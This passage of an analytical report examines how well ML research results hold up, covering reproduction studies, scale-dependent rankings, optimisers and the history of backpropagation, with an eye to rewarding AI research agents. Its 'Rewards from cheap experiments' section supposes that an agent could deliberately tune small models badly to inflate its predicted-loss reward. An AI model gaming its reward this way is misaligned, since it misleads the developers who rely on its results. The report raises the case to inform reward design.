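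In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Such rewards often brought no gain on Llama and OLMo models. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore have seen a large improvement even if the model learned no mathematics from it.

Part of the gain is probably due to a poorly measured baseline. Shao and colleagues recorded about 49% for the untrained model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The model trained on random rewards scored only six or seven points above this better-measured baseline.

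Researchers disagree about what explains the rest, and a review of the dispute, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), considers the question open. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, which limits the size of each update, amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test. The review reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems only with correct rewards, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to answers stored in the model. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found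 that random rewards can also improve some versions of OLMo-2, so the effect is not limited to Qwen.

### Capsules, pre-training and batch normalisation

Capsule networks attracted great interest in 2017, partly because Geoffrey Hinton had proposed them. A capsule is a group of neurons that represents both whether something is present and how it is positioned. Capsules for a nose and a mouth each predict where the face should be, and if the predictions agree, the network strengthens their connections to the face capsule. Hinton, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst called this procedure routing. Their network misread only 0.25% of handwritten digits and did well on overlapping ones. On small colour photographs, however, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, while the best convolutional networks were below 4%.

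In 2019 Inyoung Paik and colleagues tested five routing procedures for capsule networks and found that they often did worse than connections with equal or random strengths. In 2021 Jindong Gu and colleagues removed the components of a capsule network one at a time. They found that routing reduced its robustness, and that ordinary convolutional networks with a few of the other components added did better than the original. The 2017 scores for capsule networks were sound, but later work contradicted the explanation for them, and nobody has shown a comparable advantage on harder images. Paul Barham and Michael Isard, two Google researchers, offered a partial defence in 2019, arguing that existing software and chips ran capsules so slowly that large experiments were impractical.

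Layer-by-layer pre-training has a better claim to have been right in its time. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh trained a deep network one layer at a time, without labels, so that each layer learned the regularities in the output of the layer below. They then adjusted the whole network using labels. The network misclassified 1.25% of handwritten digits, against 1.4% for a support vector machine. In 2010 Cireșan set a record of 0.35% with plain backpropagation, although he also enlarged the training set with distorted copies of the digits. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio showed that networks with a simpler kind of neuron did not need pre-training when they had plenty of labelled data.

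An evaluator in 2012 would have called pre-training obsolete, but by 2018 learning first from unlabelled data had become central to the field. GPT and BERT learned from huge amounts of unlabelled text before being adapted to particular tasks. They trained all their layers together, so the layer-by-layer procedure from 2006 had gone. Whether the 2006 work counts as superseded or as a forerunner depends on how broadly one defines its idea.

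Batch normalisation has lasted, but the first explanation of why it works has not held up. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the method in 2015. For each neuron, the network takes the values produced by a small batch of examples, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. With this method, an image classifier reached its previous accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that the method worked because it kept the inputs to each layer stable while the earlier layers were changing.

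Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested in 2018 whether batch normalisation works by keeping the inputs to later layers stable. They added random noise after the normalisation step, with a mean and spread that kept changing. The inputs to later layers became less stable than in an ordinary network, yet training went almost as well as with standard batch normalisation. They proposed that the method instead makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, which makes larger training steps safe. That account has critics too, but thousands of engineers had confirmed that the method sped up training. A reward that required a correct explanation would have penalised batch normalisation, even though it was one of the most useful ideas of the decade.

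### Why there is no failure rate for the field

Even taken together, these studies do not show that most celebrated results fail. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues did not choose recommendation at random, and Chandak and colleagues chose papers whose claims had caused surprise. If 80% of reported gains failed in a fifth of the field and 20% failed everywhere else, the overall failure rate would be 32%, but researchers who re-examined only the fifth that looked suspicious would consistently find a rate of 80%. Re-evaluations that confirm every result are also harder to publish than those that find problems.

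Researchers who re-evaluate results can make the same mistakes as the people they check. They may tune the old method better than the new one, misread a description or use too few runs. The studies also count different things, so their figures cannot sensibly be averaged. These figures include 11 of 12 methods losing to something simple, 67.1% of papers understating at least one score, and 82% of a gain coming from answer format.

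The best-known attempt at a broader figure is by Edward Raff, who tried to implement the methods of 255 papers without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 64%, as cited in *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026). But Raff chose the papers mostly because they interested him, and a failure could be due to a bad description, a missing detail or his own mistake.

AI agents could check far more papers. Salunkhe and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, selected 100 that were cheap enough to test, and asked four agents to reproduce one result from each. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers whose authors had released code, data and trained weights. The best rate fell to 27% where the agent had to train the model and to 15% where it had to write the code. Weighting these rates by how common each situation is at the conference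 gives an overall rate of about 30%.

The 70% of results that the agents failed to reproduce are not necessarily false. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing allowance, and the most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. None of the four agents was a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The 30% is therefore at best a rough minimum for the share of results that can be reproduced within the computing allowance.

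*PaperDoctor* (2026) shows how misleading such figures can be. For papers honoured with a talk or special mention at ICML, another leading conference, its agents ran 132 of 167 planned checks, but only 19 matched the published number. For a set of papers written by AI, 13 of the 18 checks that ran matched. These results don't establish that AI systems do more reliable research than prize-winning humans, because another 68 checks on the AI-written papers never ran, and a mismatch can come from the checker as easily as from the paper.

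A usable estimate of the failure rate would need a random sample of papers, claims fixed in advance, equal tuning for old and new methods, and people to investigate each failure. Even then, it would cover published results, which are a different group from the results people come to rely on. Narang and colleagues observe that the proposals researchers and practitioners adopt tend to help reliably across many tasks. Everyone who trains a Transformer, for instance, tests residual connections again. A celebrated result is therefore much more likely to hold up if thousands of people use it than if they have only praised it.

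### Do citations favour work that holds up?

Unreliable papers can keep attracting citations, so a reward based on citations might not correct itself. In 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared papers in psychology, economics and general science journals that had passed or failed large replication projects. The papers that failed had more citations, and few of the papers that cited them after the failed replication mentioned it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggested that reviewers may apply lower standards to more interesting results.

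Raff returned to the question in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022), using a statistical model of how each paper's citations accumulate over time instead of a single total. He concluded that reproducible work probably receives more citations in machine learning and medicine, but found no such relationship in some other fields. Papers that released their code also tended to receive more citations.

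The machine learning evidence relies largely on Raff's own 255 attempts, so it shares their selection problem. A correlation also doesn't show that readers reward reliability. Well-funded groups may write clearer papers, release better code and attract more citations for other reasons. Other researchers also have more reason to get a popular paper's methods to work. Citation counts include criticism as well as approval. Paik and colleagues and Gu and colleagues each added one to the 2017 capsule paper's count by citing it to challenge it.

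## Does an idea that works at small scale still work at large scale?

Equal tuning removes one common reason why a gain fails to transfer. But two fair experiments can rank the same methods in opposite orders if one uses a thousand times more compute than the other. This matters for research agents because most of the experiments they can run are small. Small runs often predict the results of large ones, but less reliably when two methods perform similarly or when the target scale is far beyond anything tested.

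### Two curves that cross

As a model gets more compute, its loss usually falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Suppose that two invented methods follow these laws, with compute C in some convenient unit:

*first method: loss = 4C^(−0.05)*

*second method: loss = 6C^(−0.08)*

The second method starts out worse but improves faster. The losses are equal when C^0.03 = 6/4 = 1.5, which gives C = 1.5^(1/0.03), or about 740,000.

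| Compute | First method's loss | Second method's loss | Second method's compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 3.45 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 2.25 | 2.39 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.42 | 1.14 | 76 |

The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute the first method needs to match the second method's loss. The second method is worse with a student's 100,000 units of compute but far better with a company's billion, so the student and the company would both be correct in reporting opposite results.

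The student could have predicted the reversal, because the gap shrinks from 0.62 to 0.14 between the first two rows. Predicting where the curves cross is harder. If noise shifted the estimate of the second exponent from 0.08 to 0.075, with the coefficient of 6 unchanged, the predicted crossing would move from 740,000 to 11 million.

Real curves also level off towards a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Small runs are far from the floor, so they give little information about its height.

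### Designs that overtake and fall behind

The amount of training data can reverse a ranking too. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into small squares and fed them to a nearly standard Transformer as if they were words. When they trained this Vision Transformer on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet without strong regularisation (measures against memorising the data), it scored a few percentage points below similarly sized ResNets, a leading kind of convolutional network. They then trained on samples from JFT, Google's in-house collection of 303 million images. One Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed after training on 9 million images, but better after training on 90 million or more. With the full collection, Vision Transformers matched the ResNets using a quarter to a half of the compute.

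A convolutional network is built to detect the same patterns all over an image, which gives it an advantage when training data are scarce. A Vision Transformer has to learn such regularities from examples, but it can outperform a convolutional network when it has enough examples.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained a newer family of convolutional networks on a larger Google dataset and matched the published accuracy of Vision Transformers that had used similar compute. The earlier reversal therefore did not show that convolution had reached its limit, because a reversal applies only to the two designs compared and can be undone by improving one of them.

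In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), the best language model design also changed with size. Tay and colleagues trained ten designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. One of these, the Evolved Transformer, came from an automatic search. On SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests, it beat the standard Transformer by 0.2 and 0.9 points at the two smallest sizes, then trailed by 3.5, 1.2 and 3.2 points at the three larger ones. The two small leads could be due to chance, and on a question-answering test it trailed at every size.

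The Performer, which uses a form of linearised attention, started behind the standard Transformer and fell further behind as size increased. From its second-largest size to its largest, its pre-training score improved by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the standard Transformer. As in the tests by Narang and colleagues, the shared training recipe may have favoured the standard Transformer. Even so, the standard Transformer improved fastest with size but was not the best at every size, so a comparison at a single small size could have missed its main strength.

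### An advantage that grows

The change from LSTMs to Transformers may be the most important scale-dependent gain in language modelling. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 4.4.

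They then extended the curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, and a 3,360-fold gain from all the advances they counted. Two changes whose benefit depended on scale accounted for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. Most of the other changes they tested, such as newer activation functions and ways of marking word positions, gave less than a twofold gain, and that gain was about the same at every size.

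The measured rise from 7.9 to 29 is much better evidence than the figure of 352, which comes from extrapolating the curves far beyond the largest model trained. Small errors in the LSTM's exponent would change that figure a great deal, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. An earlier statistical analysis of published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found little sign that exponents had changed over time. But newer algorithms usually came with more compute, so the historical record can hardly separate their effects. Controlled experiments can separate them, though so far only at small sizes.

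*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large models, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because compute was growing. If so, a field with fixed compute budgets might have found more ideas that help small models.

Gundlach and colleagues also multiplied the gains from changes tested one at a time and predicted a 21.7-fold total improvement, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Rewarding each change according to its separate test would therefore reward more progress than took place. Any reward for improvement also depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each word, appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because compute budgets grow. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the same models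 keep a constant twofold advantage and so show no annual improvement.

### An advantage that shrinks

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's weights. Most developers use AdamW, although many papers have claimed that a newer optimiser trains models up to twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. It measured each optimiser's speed-up by how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same final loss.

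Part of the claimed advantage over AdamW came from weak baselines, since tuning AdamW's learning rate alone could double its speed in a widely copied recipe. The advantage over a well-tuned AdamW shrank as models grew. Muon and Soap, which treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting every number separately, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

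The ranking also changed with the amount of data. Muon was the best optimiser at up to four times the standard amount of text for a model's size, but Soap and one other optimiser did better at eight times the standard amount. Rankings could also change during a training run, so an agent that stopped runs early to save compute might choose the wrong optimiser.

Other researchers attribute the shrinking advantage to poorly chosen settings. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, derived rules for changing the learning rate and other settings as a model grows. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a third matrix-based optimiser stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the speed-up quickly vanished as the models grew if the wrong rules were used.

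Small tuning errors matter a lot because loss falls very slowly with compute. If the exponent is 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to roughly a 0.02/0.05 = 40% change in compute, which is as large as the disputed advantage.

Later work from the first group partly supports this explanation. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) fixed the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update to it. This raised Muon's speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters from about 10% to 20–30%. At 8 billion parameters, the modified Muon finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

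The 2025 result was therefore a fair measurement of Muon as people then used it, but a poor forecast of how well the idea could work once repaired. In the first study, Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings for 1.2 billion parameters from trends in smaller models, and they checked those settings with a full search only for AdamW. Muon's settings may have been further from the best ones than AdamW's.

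### When small runs predict large ones

Developers can estimate whether a small-scale ranking will hold by training models of increasing size, fitting a curve to the results and extending it to the size they care about. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes a team that accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. According to the paper, small runs alone cannot show whether a trend will continue, so developers still have to check the prediction with a larger run.

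An early error in scaling laws shows how results from small models can mislead at larger scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should increase model size much faster than training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. The 2020 conclusion was wrong partly because of choices that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two recipes are about equally efficient in the range Kaplan's group tested, but that the gap grows beyond it, reaching a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets.

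Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 settings at each size, they could not fit a reliable law. With 64 settings the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of including a good setting on the smaller model and 73% on the larger. If a research agent tests its idea on a tiny model with only a handful of settings, the result may depend mostly on whether one of those settings happened to suit the model.

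Lourie and colleagues found that, even with good tuning, predictions held for only about one order of magnitude in model size. When they fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor.

Lourie and colleagues applied the method to whether a Transformer should normalise the numbers before or after each block of computation. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". Lourie and colleagues recovered that answer from three model sizes, in experiments that used about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. But when they let each design have its own floor, the curves implied that "after" would eventually perform better, at sizes they had not tested. They preferred "before" partly because the other design was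 harder to tune at every size. They also knew the accepted answer in advance, so their result is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about an open question.

The 67-billion-parameter forecast succeeded despite these limits because predicting how well one recipe will do is easier than ranking two recipes that perform similarly. With an exponent of 0.05, a forecast that is 1% off still looks very accurate, but the error corresponds to about 20% of the compute. That is more than the speed-up Wen and colleagues measured for plain Muon at their largest size.

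Extrapolation also works better for loss than for abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. They avoid this problem by comparing losses, since models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities if their losses are equal. This method doesn't work when the idea being tested changes the data.

Small runs can still help researchers choose data if they lower the learning rate. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared small and large models' rankings of data mixtures, in a project of more than 20,000 runs. At standard learning rates, the correlation between the rankings was below 0.75. Training the small models with much lower learning rates raised it above 0.92.

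Another approach is to correct small-scale results by learning from past errors. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) describes a system that does this for industrial recommendation models, using earlier changes whose full-scale effects are already known. On seven new changes, the correction cut the error by 67% for one prediction of clicks but by only 10% for one prediction of purchases. Overall, the system used 79–88% less compute. Seven changes are too few to establish how well it works, and a correction learned from familiar changes may not work for an unusual one.

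### Rewards from cheap experiments

Suppose a developer rewards an agent according to how much its idea reduces loss in a run of 100,000 units. The agent would receive −0.14 for proposing the second method in the worked example, although that method would cut compute by a factor of 76 at a billion units. It would also receive more for an optimiser whose speed-up falls from 1.4 to 1.1 as models grow than for one with a steady speed-up of 1.2. Repeating the small runs would not correct either mistake, because the ranking is accurate at that size and the error appears only in larger runs. The developer would just become more confident in it.

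Rewarding the agent for a low predicted loss at full scale would be better, but it would give the agent a reason to tune its smallest models badly. If the agent raises the loss at 1,000 units by 2% and reports an honest result at 100,000, the fitted curve becomes steeper and the predicted loss at a billion units falls by about 4%. That looks like the effect of 2.2 times as much compute. The developer would need to control the tuning or have a separate system do it.

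Occasional large runs would provide a further check, but only if they included some ideas that did badly at small scale. If the developer tested only the small-scale winners, it would find the ideas that stop helping at large scale, but not the rejected ideas that had needed more compute.

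## Were the delays caused by missing evidence, missing compute or the research community?

An idea that needs more compute than anyone has will fail every test that people can run. Recognition may also be slow because an idea's value is hard to judge even from good results, or because researchers overlook results that should have convinced them. Compute and data explain most of the delay between backpropagation's success in small networks in 1986 and its success in computer vision in 2012. They explain much less of the delay before 1986, when the experiments that later changed minds were already feasible but other researchers' doubts discouraged people from running them.

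### What each explanation predicts

If an idea's value was hard to know, informed people who had seen every existing result would still have disagreed about it. Rumelhart and Hinton disagreed about backpropagation in 1982, although both understood the mathematics.

If missing compute or data delayed an idea, its value should become visible soon after they arrive. Several groups may also rediscover the idea around then, since they all get the new machines. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives the example of Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a programmable mechanical computer designed in 1837. Babbage never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. About a century later, when electronic parts were available, other people reinvented memory and conditional branching and showed that they worked.

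A long delay alone does not show whether the cause was missing evidence, missing compute or the research community. The community was at fault only if researchers ignored strong results that existed at the time, and a hunch that later proved right does not count as a strong result.

### How much did compute matter?

In his Serious Science lecture on feedforward networks, Schmidhuber estimates that computers of the 1980s were 10,000 times faster per dollar than those of the 1960s. He says that was enough for the first backpropagation experiments on fairly cheap desktop machines. His other estimate, a thousandfold improvement between 1970 and 1985, is not independent support, because both figures match his rule that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, applied over 20 and 15 years.

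If the thousandfold figure is right, a calculation that took an hour in 1985 would have taken about six weeks on a machine of the same price in 1970. Researchers in 1970 could use large shared computers instead, but time on them was scarce. Werbos took computer courses at Harvard partly to get the machine time that came with them.

The decisive experiments on backpropagation were small enough to run on the large computers of the early 1970s. The dates of its rediscoveries don't fit neatly with the idea that missing compute caused the delay either. Rumelhart and Parker both derived it in 1982, as one would expect if cheaper computers were responsible, but control engineers had versions of it around 1960, and Linnainmaa and Werbos had theirs by about 1971.

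Missing compute better explains the delay after 1986. Hooker calls it a hardware lottery when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the delayed recognition of deep networks. An ordinary processor (CPU) moves data to and from memory through a single channel, so it spends much of its time waiting when it multiplies large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in a neural network. GPUs, developed for games and film graphics, do many simple multiplications at once. Hooker notes that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats, and that a project a year later did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

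Engineers tried to build special hardware for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s. According to Hooker, these efforts failed because custom chips were too expensive to keep improving and there was no consumer market to pay for them. Video games later provided that market for GPUs.

The value of deep networks became clear fairly soon after the necessary hardware and data arrived. Jung and Oh ran neural networks on a GPU in 2004, Cireșan set his record in 2010, and AlexNet won in 2012 using a photograph collection that had existed only since 2009. Two groups reached similar designs within about a year of each other. By Schmidhuber's rule, computing became roughly 160,000 times cheaper between 1986 and 2012.

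Hooker goes too far, however, in writing that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on CPUs. Schmidhuber's lecture cites a 2003 paper in which backpropagation trained networks of up to seven layers. The simpler neuron that let researchers drop pre-training in 2011 also needed no new hardware. It outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and Schmidhuber points out that Fukushima had introduced it in 1969. Cheaper computing made such ideas easier to try, but researchers still had to think of combining them.

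Hooker's argument about software is weaker. She notes that LISP and Prolog, the favourite programming languages of AI researchers until the mid-1990s, suited logic much better than neural networks. This probably slowed people down, yet Hinton wrote his first backpropagation program in LISP over a weekend. Favourable hardware did not guarantee success either. Hooker says that Japan's fifth-generation computer project, among others, designed machines for logic programming, but this did not keep that approach dominant. She admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so a hardware lottery suspected in hindsight is difficult to prove.

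### The Perceptrons controversy

The best-known argument for blaming the research community concerns the book *Perceptrons* (1969). In it, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that there were severe limits on networks like Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, which used on-off neurons and learned in only one layer.

The simplest limit is that a single neuron cannot detect when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and the proof takes only a few lines. The neuron multiplies its inputs, each 0 or 1, by weights w₁ and w₂, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the neuron also fires when both inputs are 1.

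A hidden layer solves the problem. One hidden neuron fires if at least one input is 1, another fires if both are, and the output neuron fires only when the first is on and the second is off. The theorems were correct, but they did not show that networks with trainable hidden layers would fail.

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) disputes the account that later became standard, in which Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks could make no further progress and researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran, a sociologist, found that researchers at the time could interpret the results in different ways. In his view, the official interpretation prevailed because symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit rules, was becoming an established field with its own funding and authorities. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*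 (Olazaran, 1991) dates the end of the controversy to the late 1960s and its reopening to the late 1980s. Olazaran argues that once a scientific dispute is closed, the losing side finds it increasingly hard to get a hearing because the winners' view becomes part of normal research.

The community can be at fault only if strong results existed, and Schmidhuber says they did. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, published a method that built a deep network one layer at a time. It fitted each layer by regression and used separate data to find and remove unnecessary neurons. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. Amari and his student had also trained a network with two adjustable layers in Japan. Schmidhuber complains that Minsky did not cite this work or later correct *Perceptrons*. If he is right, English-speaking researchers overlooked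 networks that had already overcome the limits described in that book, which is the best evidence in this history for blaming the community.

American researchers nevertheless had reasons for doubt. Rosenblatt had found only makeshift rules for training a hidden layer, and Widrow's group had failed to find a general one. In an interview published in 1991, Minsky, who had a stake in the dispute, called the story about lost military funding a myth and said the real problem had been a lack of good ideas.

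Olazaran's approach assumes that technical superiority never explains why one side won, because the dispute decides which side counts as superior. The approach can therefore show how money and authority affected the outcome, but not that the evidence would have led to a different one. The official history also leaves out some effects of *Perceptrons*. Rumelhart had read the book and concluded that somebody had to find a way to train more than one layer.

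Werbos's difficulties in the 1970s show how a community can delay recognition without ignoring any evidence. His committee doubted the method and sent him to find a patron, so the experiments that could have persuaded others never took place. He also recalled that a government sponsor kept a report explaining the method out of circulation, and that the Department of Energy long refused to let him publish a later application because it was politically sensitive. If his memory is accurate, other researchers could not have responded to that work because they couldn't read it.

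Trying backpropagation was more persuasive than arguing about it. When Rumelhart showed it to Terrence Sejnowski in 1983, Sejnowski soon found that it was about ten times as fast as the Boltzmann machine he was working on.

### Attention in large fields and across disciplines

Today a good idea is more likely to be overlooked because so many papers are published. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They argue that readers who face too many papers rely on well-known work to make sense of a field, and that when many new ideas arrive at once, they keep each other from spreading.

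In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The least-cited half's share of citations fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. Across all fields, the yearly list of the 50 most-cited papers changed less as fields grew. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

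Papers that reached the top 0.1% took a median of nine years to do so in a small field, but less than a year in the largest. Attention's quick rise fits this pattern. But researchers can measure recognition lags only for papers that eventually succeed. A field's average lag could therefore shorten because slow starters no longer succeed, even if the field has become worse at finding good ideas.

Chu and Evans found that field size had an effect beyond the passage of time, although they could not rule out other causes. A blog post about their study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls it very plausible that progress slows in large fields, but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning. Attention was such a tool, because any translation group could add it and compare scores. Overcrowding probably does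 not explain why backpropagation was neglected in the 1970s, since few people worked on neural networks then.

Boundaries between disciplines are a more plausible explanation. Ke and colleagues found that about 80% of the 1,000 sleeping beauties with the highest beauty coefficients had received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Linnainmaa's thesis on rounding errors would fit this pattern. Kanal wondered whether he would have paid more attention to Werbos's thesis if its title had mentioned training neural networks.

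However, citations from other disciplines do not prove that those disciplines were slow, because they may have had no earlier use for the work. Ke and colleagues describe a 1977 paper by Zachary with data on a small social network. The paper went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, then became important in network science after a 2002 paper used its data to test a method for finding groups. Nobody had ignored a solution to an existing problem in that case, but researchers arguably did with backpropagation. Widrow's group was looking for a way to train hidden layers in the early 1960s, when control engineers already had the basic calculation.

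An author's obscurity doesn't explain every delay either. Citations to a 1935 paper by Einstein and two colleagues began to rise sharply only in 1994. Ke and colleagues found that the top sleeping beauties in physics cluster in a few topics, and that papers on the same topic have very similar citation histories. This suggests that a whole topic can be premature, whoever writes about it.

### Applying the tests

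The table applies the three tests to the main delays.

| Delay | Did informed people disagree? | Did value show soon after compute or data arrived? | Did researchers ignore strong results? | Main cause (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1974–1986 | Yes | Partly; small tests were affordable earlier | Some foreign work on deep networks, by Schmidhuber's account | Doubts that kept people from running feasible experiments |
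| Backpropagation, 1986–2012 | Yes, about deep networks | Yes | Some, such as the seven-layer networks of 2003 | Compute and data |
| LSTM, 1997–2009 | Probably (inference) | Partly; it also needed new inventions | Some, on formal languages | Compute and missing inventions |
| Attention without recurrence, 2014–2017 | Unclear | No; chips from 2013 would have been enough | No sign of it | Nobody had put the design together |

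The last column is based on a guess about which single change would have ended each delay soonest. In 1974, a willing supervisor and some computer time might have produced the evidence of 1986 within a year or two. In 1997, the LSTM would not have won a handwriting contest even if researchers had thought more highly of it, because the forget gate and CTC did not exist yet. The guess about the LSTM is less certain, because wider interest in 1997 might have led to those inventions sooner.

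### How the causes reinforce each other

The causes are hard to separate because a research community decides which ideas get compute, people and money. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), these decisions can reinforce themselves, because once a type of model is recognised, more researchers work on it and tune it, which improves its results.

Suppose each doubling of the number of groups working on a method adds one point to its best score. Eight groups work on a popular method and one works on a rival, so the extra work adds three points to the popular method's score. If the rival would be two points better after equal effort, it still scores one point lower. A careful reader of the published results would prefer the popular method, and more groups would join it next year. The groups' earlier choices have made the evidence misleading, even though nobody has ignored any of it and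 the rival may not need more compute per run.

Chip design extends this process over years. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and says that it pays for itself only if its intended use lasts more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for models that already have customers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes the same point about research tools in general, which affect what people study but are designed around the dominant approach. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware made for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which might prove better in the long run. This is speculation, since nobody has shown that text diffusion would be the better approach on hardware designed for it.

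### What each cause means for a reward

A developer who has the resources to run the deciding experiment can do so and reward the agent within days, instead of waiting for the research community to judge the idea. The same applies once new hardware makes an old idea testable. Systematically retrying older methods as chips improved might have shortened the six years between the first neural networks on GPUs and Cireșan's record.

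However, a single experiment tests only one implementation of an idea. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) measures how much results vary when different programs carry out the same idea. In an example with a typical amount of variation, twelve programs scored between 86.25% and 87.5% on 160 test items, a difference of two items. A difference that small would rarely matter for an idea with a large effect, but it could determine which of two similar ideas scores higher. Rewarding the best of twelve programs would also exaggerate the idea's value.

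Citations are a faulty label when the community has ignored good published results. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* calls valid findings that a field overlooks "loss" and invalid findings that it accepts "reign of error". Training the agent on citations would penalise it for the overlooked findings and reward it for the accepted errors. If Chu and Evans are right that authors in large fields struggle to be read unless they cite famous papers, citation-based rewards would also favour proposals tied to well-known work. Waiting longer to count citations would not help while the neglect lasted. The developer would do better to replicate the important results, then base the reward on what the published results show.

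An early signal to learn from is absent only when the machines or data needed to test an idea do not exist. In 1986, neither experiments nor the existing papers could have shown that backpropagation would take over computer vision. *First Tragedy, then Parse* recommends that researchers anticipate new hardware and develop algorithms for it in advance. A developer could likewise record how much compute each untestable idea needs and return to it later. By Schmidhuber's rule, a test costing a thousand times today's budget would become affordable in about 15 years. Until then, the developer could extrapolate from small runs, but this would miss any advantage that appears only at large scale.

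A paper with three citations after five years could have been held back by missing evidence, missing compute or the research community, or it could be worthless. A developer can narrow the possibilities with fairly little effort by checking whether the paper already contains results that support its claim and estimating how much compute a fair test would need.

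## How well do early judgements predict later importance?

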